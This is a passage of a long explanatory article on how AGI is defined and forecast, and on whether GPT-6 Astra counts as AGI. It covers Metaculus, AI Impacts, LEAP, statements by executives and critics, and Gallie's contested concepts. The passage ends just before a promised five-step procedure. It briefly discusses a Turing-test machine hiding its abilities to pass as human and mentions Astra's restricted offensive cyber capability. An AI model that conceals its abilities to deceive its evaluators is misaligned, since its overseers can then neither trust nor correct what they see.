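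| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Questions | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the meaning of ambiguous pronouns | At least 90% on average across exam questions from many fields |
| Technical skill | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
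| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |
| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could easily do everything | At least some people could do everything |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judge asks difficult questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the system has to work out that "it" is the trophy.

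Both questions also require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress while it builds the car. This excludes a collection of specialised programs. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also excluded such a collection by referring to "a system".

Metaculus has changed the criteria for general AI at least once. The version on Manifold also requires 75% accuracy in every field of the exam questions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves a copy from March 2026, lists only the 90% average. A system that is hopeless at law can now make up for it in chemistry, much as a high score in one ability can hide a low one in Hendrycks and colleagues' total. (Hendrycks also led the work on both the exam questions and the programming problems.)

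### How much of the gap is the robot?

The two medians are three years and two months apart. Only the general AI question involves a robot, but the gap does not necessarily mean that forecasters expect robotics to take about three years longer than everything else.

But the two questions also differ in almost every other way. The general AI question has a longer and more hostile Turing test and includes a programming test. It leaves out the SAT and the video game, so it isn't simply the first question with a robot added. A system could in principle build the model Ferrari and pass the other tests for general AI while failing at Montezuma's Revenge, in which case general AI would arrive before weakly general AI. To find out how much the robot matters, somebody would have to ask the same forecasters about general AI with and without the model car.

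Someone who took the question titles at face value would also conclude from the forecasts that superintelligence will arrive before general intelligence. Metaculus asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer in October was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so this doesn't prove that any individual forecaster is inconsistent.

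Two forecasts with identical criteria can still have different headline dates, even if the forecasters agree completely, because one may report the median and the other the average. The "expected" date for general AI on Manifold's copy, 2036, was an average. If somebody thinks that 2028, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2090 are equally likely, the median is 2030 but the average is 2043, because the one very late date raises it.

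### How the medians moved

The next table shows the medians at different times. The summer 2025 figures come from copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 2 months |
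| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 7 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

In the year to July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost 16 months later, so the expected wait grew by almost four months. Over the next three months, that date moved nearly a year earlier, and the median date for general AI moved about two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those three months, but the medians alone can't show why forecasters changed their minds.

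Earlier changes were much larger. Around 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. In 2020 the median was about 2070, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). That report, for the research organisation RAND, is a useful overview, though language models wrote most of the text and the researchers then checked it. After the move to 2031, the median stayed in the early 2030s for about three years, while AI systems improved greatly.

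In the October forecast for weakly general AI, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the answer to the question is the date when someone first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the judges rule on it later. Some forecasters may have thought that such a system already existed. Others may not have updated their predictions.

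### Old criteria, new machines

Some of the criteria have become hard to apply to the systems of 2026. To qualify as weakly general, a system's training data must include no more than nine SAT exams. This was a sensible way to prevent cheating in 2020, but developers now train models on much of the internet, where old exams and discussions of them are common. A model might therefore score far above the 75th percentile and still fail to qualify. To check whether its model met the condition, a developer would have to search the training data, and outsiders would have to trust the result.

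The video game test has a similar problem. The system is supposed to learn the game from the screen and the controls in under 100 hours of play, but a language model may have been trained on several complete guides before it starts. The criteria don't specify whether that training counts as practice.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the criteria for weakly general AI because it is the only one that involves an opponent. A judge can keep looking for a weakness, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed. A machine can also fail the test by being too good. If it translates a page into Hungarian in two seconds, the judge will know that it isn't a person, so it has to hide some of its abilities. Companies have little commercial reason to train a model to do this.

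The robot criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because one successful demonstration is enough. A robot with a 5% chance of assembling the car on each attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Its makers could publish a video of the success, which would be decent evidence that the robot can do the job but would give people little reason to buy it.

If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. They have detailed criteria to apply, but they would still have to decide what to do about the nine exams.

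### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about two outcomes that sound almost identical. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

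A gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. Counting tasks and counting jobs can give different answers under OpenAI's charter, but the difference disappears once machines can do every task, since occupations consist of tasks. If anything, full automation of labour should come first, because some things people do aren't part of anybody's job.

Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 is unlikely to be due to a difference between the two groups of researchers. No respondent had to reconcile the two dates, and many would probably have changed one of their answers if they had seen both questions.

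Grace and colleagues didn't know what caused the gap, but they pointed to differences in how they had asked the questions. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group estimated when machines would be able to do several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, before considering all occupations. Someone who has just imagined a robot performing surgery may find it easier to think of the job that will take longest to automate. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring a difficult case to mind.

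Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour comes later because companies must adopt the technology after it becomes capable enough. This explanation doesn't fit the survey's instructions, which told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what would be adopted. Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in the words of an older survey, as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much easier than doing every task better than people, so the description makes the gap between the forecasts look more reasonable than it is.

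The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, at 104 years, with medians of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation of labour. By 2023 the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the labour date 48 years earlier. AI Impacts published a newer HLMI median of 2042 in September 2026, but because the two dates have moved by such different amounts, it would be a mistake to forecast full automation by adding the 2023 gap of 69 years to 2042.

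The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Researchers can ask for the year by which an outcome has a 50% chance of happening, or they can name a year and ask for the chance. A forecast reported only as "2047" doesn't show which question was asked. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Sarma and colleagues also mention an old suspicion that forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though they note that it rests on limited data. The HLMI medians from 2023 and 2026 fit this pattern, at 24 and 16 years away, but the 2022 median, at 38 years away, does not.

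### When most of a panel agrees

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. In one question, AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has. The institute gave them a demanding standard, under which AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

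The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so reporting it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held both median views would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It would reach 50% when the chance assuming arrival before 2100 reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, some time after 2050.

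This calculation is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. An example with three invented experts shows how far off it can be.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
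| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median expert in this table puts the overall chance at 20%. The real figure for LEAP could be above or below 40%, and calculating it would require each panelist's pair of answers.

Letting the panel decide has an advantage over the Metaculus criteria because panelists can take into account problems that nobody could foresee in 2020, such as which exams would end up in training data. But it also makes the forecast partly about the panelists. If a system met the standard in 2040 but a majority of the panel didn't accept this until 2045, the answer would be 2045. Few of today's panelists are likely to be around in 2099, so an expert who gives AGI a good chance of arriving that late is also predicting the judgement of people who haven't joined yet.

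### Betting on an announcement

Some forecasting questions depend on what a company claims. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. The answer would have been the same if GPT-5 had been AGI and OpenAI had not said so.

The chance that a company announces AGI depends on how likely it is to build AGI and on how willing it is to claim success, whether or not it has succeeded. Suppose that a cautious company has a 30% chance of building AGI this year. It would announce success 40% of the time if it succeeded and 10% of the time if it failed, so the chance of an announcement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. A boastful competitor has only a 10% chance of building AGI, but it would announce success 60% of the time if it succeeded and 20% of the time if it failed. Its chance of an announcement is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9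 × 0.2 = 24%, which is higher than the cautious company's even though it is less likely to build AGI.

A company's willingness to claim AGI can also change overnight. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI when it and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract in April 2026. A forecaster might reasonably have lowered the odds of a declaration that day, even though OpenAI's models had not changed.

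The wording of such questions also causes disputes. In early November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI. A month later, Integral AI announced its "AGI-capable" model. This counted only if the company was a major lab and "AGI-capable" meant AGI. Statements by individual executives are also hard to classify. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Greg Brockman suggested people might one day see Astra as the arrival of AGI, while OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Two markets on "OpenAI announces AGI" could reasonably treat that remark differently.

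The main Metaculus questions can also resolve if a developer credibly states that a system meets the listed criteria. This is safer than relying on a general claim of AGI, because other people can at least ask the developer to demonstrate a listed task, such as assembling the model car.

Announcement questions are quick and easy to settle, and they are useful to people who care about the announcement itself, such as investors who expect share prices to jump. But people who own shares in AI companies may want a prediction market to show that AGI is close, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a wealthy bettor can move the price in a market with few participants.

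### Comparing two dates

Before comparing two forecasts, a reader should check which tasks each one requires a system to do, how well, how reliably and at what cost, and who decides whether it has succeeded. The table lists these criteria for the main forecasts, with the newest median for each.

| Forecast | Tasks | Level | Who decides | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests on a computer | Within reach of a typical graduate | The author and two experts, if there is a dispute | 2027 |
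| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, one with a robot | Within reach of some people | The author and two experts, if there is a dispute | 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Nobody | 2042 |
| LEAP | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Most panelists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates are the earliest, and the Metaculus criteria cover by far the fewest tasks. Sarma and colleagues expect this of forecasting sites in general, because a question needs concrete criteria to be settled, and such criteria are usually easier to meet than what people mean by AGI. A forecaster could believe all four dates without contradiction.

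HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. In its best run on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more per game. This would count as a success on a test of skill alone, but it would not be enough for HLMI.

The reliability a definition requires can change the forecast just as much. A robot that builds the model car once in 20 attempts could qualify on Metaculus, but an employer comparing machines with workers would insist on a low failure rate, and the last few failures could take years to eliminate.

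Two forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first time a capability exists, its widespread use, and its measurable effects on society. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since anyone with an internet connection can use new software on the day it comes out, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Jack Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its own successor is about the first time that capability exists, inside a single company.

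Definitions don't account for every difference between forecasts. HLMI should be harder to reach than LEAP's standard because it covers physical work and LEAP's doesn't, yet its median forecast is eight years earlier. LEAP's higher standard of performance and the time a panel needs to agree could each explain some of this gap, but the two surveys also asked different people.

People can also disagree widely when the definition is clear. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. Mathematicians have well-established ways of deciding whether a proof is correct, so there was little room to dispute what would count as a solution. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

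## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, at a time when Metaculus users still expected general AI to be years away. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

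### Brockman's opinion

Brockman made the remark at a press briefing when asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. The AGI Society links the quotation to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but that transcript doesn't contain it.

Greg Brockman ended the GPT-6 Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but he left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a sharp threshold that anyone could measure mathematically.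 Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* criticizes this as convenient, because nobody can refute a feeling.

Days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*).

Brockman gave no definition of AGI, and reporters supplied different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the phrase about economically valuable work from OpenAI's charter. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", which comes from a different OpenAI document. A reader could easily have thought Brockman meant either one.

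Brockman came closer to a criterion in his Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that what mattered was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He didn't mind whether it stored its memories in the neural network or in written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they regard some such workarounds as contortions that hide a missing ability. Brockman also didn't specify how much a system must learn or how long it must remember. His prediction that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold" depends on people's opinions as well as on what the models can do.

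Earlier in 2026 he had used a more definite standard. R&D World reports that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. OpenAI's own results suggest that Astra falls short of this. It scored 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of multi-step workflows. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so these scores don't measure the share of ordinary office work Astra can do, but a system that could do almost anything on a computer should probably score higher.

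### Huang's billion-dollar app

Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang stood to gain from being believed. He gave no definition or test, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. He could still be right, but he offered no evidence that a sceptic could check.

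Huang had already announced AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. That time he was responding to a test set by Fridman, who asked when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang said that AI had already achieved AGI. His example was an agent that makes an app which goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

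Like the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, this test depends on the market as well as ability. It also depends heavily on luck. If each of 100,000 agents launches an app with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The winning agent needn't be more intelligent than the others. Huang's own comparison with Nvidia suggests that the test leaves out the ability to keep a complicated business going for decades.

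Huang softened the March claim almost immediately, conceding that AI might not yet match human capability, according to TechSpot. TechSpot also reports that on an earnings call in the summer he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Most researchers would call an AI narrow if it had reached human level only at certain tasks. By September he had dropped both the test and the qualification about certain tasks.

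### The AGI Society looks for evidence

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The society's list is much broader than the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch posts. It starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, the origin of the Turing test, and includes Wozniak's coffee test, psychometric tests and Nilsson's employment test of whether machines can do people's jobs. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. The list also includes DeepMind's levels, Atari games, robot control, scientific discovery by robots and the safety record of self-driving cars.

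ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but most of the other direct evidence comes from OpenAI. The next table lists the main results from the society's report.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic professional work | 59.3% |
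| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs with typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert exam questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Astra scores higher on research mathematics, which hardly anyone can do, than on office workflows. The scores are on different scales, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to infer general ability from the most impressive result.

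For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society found only evidence about earlier GPT models. It is often reasonable to assume that a newer model would do at least as well, but less so for a test of imitation, which a machine can fail by being too capable.

The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The evaluations it describes, none of which requires a robot, cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

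### Which system gets the credit?

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. People arguing that AGI had arrived could cite this result, but OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI later used Astra to write the proof in a form that software can check, and then to verify it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

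This rule exists because a claim of generality is about what one system can do. Suppose one model proves theorems but can't organise a trip, while another organises trips but can't do algebra. Together they cover both tasks, but neither is general, and the pair might fail at a job that required both skills at once. Metaculus' questions contain a similar rule.

It arguably makes little difference to a mathematician or an employer which model did the work, and OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural. These points fairly support the claim that AI as a whole, or OpenAI, has reached AGI, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

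Astra has a smaller version of the same problem. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software. But the versions released in September block the most advanced cyber capabilities, so customers can't use everything the tested system can do.

### Forrester's yes

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang's conclusion and provides the definition he left out. Forrester, a research and advisory company, published it in August 2025, too early to have written the definition to fit Astra. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, using three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools.

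The company expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. At the first stage, AGI works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and recognises gaps in its knowledge but does not reliably fill them. Forrester judges that Astra has reached this stage.

- Tool-building is the clearest pass. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote its own libraries of Python code to help it solve them. The first stage only requires combining existing tools.
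- Self-learning is a narrow pass. Astra noticed what it didn't know and corrected itself, but what it learned in a run was lost when the run ended. Forrester adds that Astra needed a harness that preserved its memory.
- Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Current models can clarify a goal through conversation, if unreliably. They don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to someone's preferences over months.

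AGI is supposed to act autonomously across domains, but a system can reach the first stage, "competent" AGI, while working in a single domain under close supervision. A good bookkeeping program that asked sensible questions and wrote its own small tools might qualify, though few people would call it generally intelligent. Two of the three passes also depend on the same set of games, which take people minutes, so they are weak evidence that Astra can manage related tasks over days.

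Forrester claims that AGI came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible. Its own forecast for the first stage was 2026 to 2030.

### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, replied to Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

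1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters, including things the text only implies.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
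6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again almost alone.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again almost alone.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

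Marcus and Brundage require a system to do eight of the ten tasks. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is a fair objection to the three involving prizes. Almost no human could do any of those three, but a system that did the other seven perfectly would still need one of them to reach eight.

But the AGI Society describes eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and strong evidence needn't be a requirement. Winning the Nobel Prize in Physics is strong evidence that somebody is good at physics, but most good physicists haven't won it. If a system managed only seven of the tasks, Brundage would lose the bet, but that wouldn't show that the system wasn't AGI.

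Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to develop *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to the bet. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks for the bet in December 2024, before the definition came out in October 2025. Marcus can be criticised for using two standards that give different answers, but he didn't invent the harder tasks in response to Astra.

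Some of the evidence about Astra does bear on the list. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for the fourth task, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, but one proof doesn't show that it could handle an arbitrary one. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract, which is much easier than writing a persuasive brief.

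Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, set a much lower bar. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is only a prediction, but it is easy to test. A single clear example would count heavily against the claim that Astra matches people's full range of cognitive abilities.

### Language, data and a creative spark

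Some people think AGI arrived years before the announcement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Developers train a language model to predict the next word, and to do this well it has to learn a great deal about the world. People can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

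Some people with brain damage can't understand or produce words but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models. His criterion requires only breadth, so a system can meet it while doing many things badly, as Morris and colleagues objected in 2023.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees for almost the opposite reason. He thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to learn from the whole internet or use huge amounts of computing power for a simple query. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less and to learn much better. This resembles Chollet's measure, but it would be too strict as a definition because people would fail it. A less strict version, which current models would also fail, would require a machine to learn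 from about as much information as a person does.

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is hardly an objection to calling it AGI, because human-level ability is ability that some human has. If Astra could do everything Goertzel can, that would be a strong argument for calling it AGI. The lack of creativity is a better objection, and could in principle be tested by having judges compare original work by Astra and by people without knowing which is which.

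### Astra against the definitions

The next table applies the main definitions to Astra. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred here from the published evidence. The other verdicts come from the person or organisation named in the row.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 59.3% on professional work, 41.4% on workflows, no physical work | Not met* |
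| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No published ranking against skilled adults | Untested* |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten mental abilities | No published score | Untested* |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on 55 games, depending on the harness | Untested beyond the games* |
| Integral AI | Learn new skills safely, without data or help, using no more energy than a person | Learned new games alone, at about $340 each | Not met* |
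| Recursive AI | Do AI research and development without people | People still set OpenAI's research priorities | Not met* |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | No published robot trial | Untested* |
| Wang and Sun's top level | Do almost anything people need in daily life, in a robot body | Astra is software without a body | Not met* |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Cost far more per game than human testers | Not met* |
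| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four tests, one of which is assembling a model car | No published attempt at the car | Untested* |
| Forrester, first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools, under supervision | Wrote its own tools and corrected itself during games | Met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do at least eight of ten tasks | No published attempt at all ten | Untested* |
| Agüera y Arcas | Handle an open-ended range of tasks through language | Answers questions and does work in many fields | Met, as earlier models had |
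| Bach | Learn and reason well from little data and computing power | OpenAI's largest training run yet | Not met |

The two definitions that Astra meets don't require it to match people at most tasks. Forrester's first stage allows close supervision, and Agüera y Arcas counts a system's breadth even where it performs poorly.

The verdict on OpenAI's charter is the most debatable. The scores aren't compared with those of workers in each occupation, so a cautious reader could write "untested". But OpenAI has to show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and a system that fails more than half of a set of workflows is unlikely to do that. Business Standard reasonably concludes that Astra comes closer to the charter's requirement of autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model, though it could do so without meeting the requirement.

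Astra would probably not count as AGI if somebody ran the tests in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper requires full marks for storing long-term memories, and Astra would fall short there if Forrester is right that it loses what it learned when a run ends.

The energy criterion is easier to settle. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. Only part of that price pays for electricity, but even if electricity made up just a thousandth of it, Astra would have used about 500 times as much energy as the player's brain, or about 100 times as much as the player's whole body. This excludes training, which took far more energy.

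### After the announcements

Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors hardly reacted to Huang's post. The post also had no effect on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because the companies had removed the AGI clause in April.

Governments had no procedure that depended on the claim either. Brockman said the US government had reviewed Astra before its release and asked for no changes. Constantin explains that this review was voluntary and wasn't an approval, while the European Commission can only start evaluating a model once it is on the market. Neither process involved deciding whether Astra was AGI.

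OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity risk had much larger effects than the AGI claim. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He was worried about whether developers could align and monitor such models, a concern that applies whether or not they are called AGI.

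As far as public reports show, OpenAI has not followed Brockman's remark with a formal declaration, and neither he nor Huang has withdrawn his claim. Forrester, which sells help with AI planning, advises companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and ask whether their plans still make sense. A company could do this exercise just as well by listing what Astra can and can't do.

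## Proposals for judging claims without an agreed definition

GPT-6 Astra meets two of the main definitions of AGI, falls short of several others and remains untested against the rest. Further tests would show whether it meets some of the untested definitions, but not which definition ought to count. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to choose one. They ask how people can judge a claim of AGI while its definition is in dispute, or argue that nobody needs to judge such claims.

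### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disagreeing about certain concepts, however much evidence they have and however clearly they think. He called these concepts "essentially contested". His examples were art, democracy, social justice and Christianity.

Pennanen's *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* describes an imaginary sport that Gallie used to explain such concepts. It resembles bowling, and one team relies on speed while others rely on direction, height or spin. The sport has no official judges, so the team with the most supporters counts as the champions. Supporters of the other teams accept the count but still believe their own team plays best, because they disagree about what good play is.

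In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea to AGI. Intelligence is a term of praise, it has many parts, its meaning changes with new cases, and rival camps know they use the word differently. If AGI is contested in this way, better AI systems won't end the argument by themselves. The next table compares AGI with all seven of Gallie's conditions.

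| Gallie's condition | AGI |
|---|---|
| The concept credits a valued achievement | Mostly; companies race to build it, though some people dread it |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as breadth, performance, learning and autonomy |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes; Chollet puts learning first, OpenAI's charter paid work |
| Its meaning can change with circumstances | Yes; "any task" became "any task at a computer" |
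| Each side knows that others use the term differently | Yes |
| All sides accept an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides improves the achievement | Possibly; rival tests have exposed different weaknesses |

Aguilera Briones does not specify the original example. The best candidate is probably the human mind, since almost every definition compares machines with people. But the camps disagree about which people and which of their abilities matter, so choosing it would settle very little.

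Pennanen also reports a serious objection to Gallie. If two people apply a word by different criteria, they may be using two concepts rather than disagreeing about one. Some of the dispute about AGI is like this, and it disappears when people use separate names, such as "high-level machine intelligence" or "Recursive AI". People still disagree about which of these things deserves the name AGI, along with the attention and money that come with it.

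Gallie didn't rule out temporary agreements made for practical reasons. Two companies can agree on a definition of AGI for the length of a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft tried to do, without settling how everyone else should define it.

### Judging a claim step by step

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for judging claims of AGI and tries it on an invented claim, typical of the years 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The procedure amounts to five steps:

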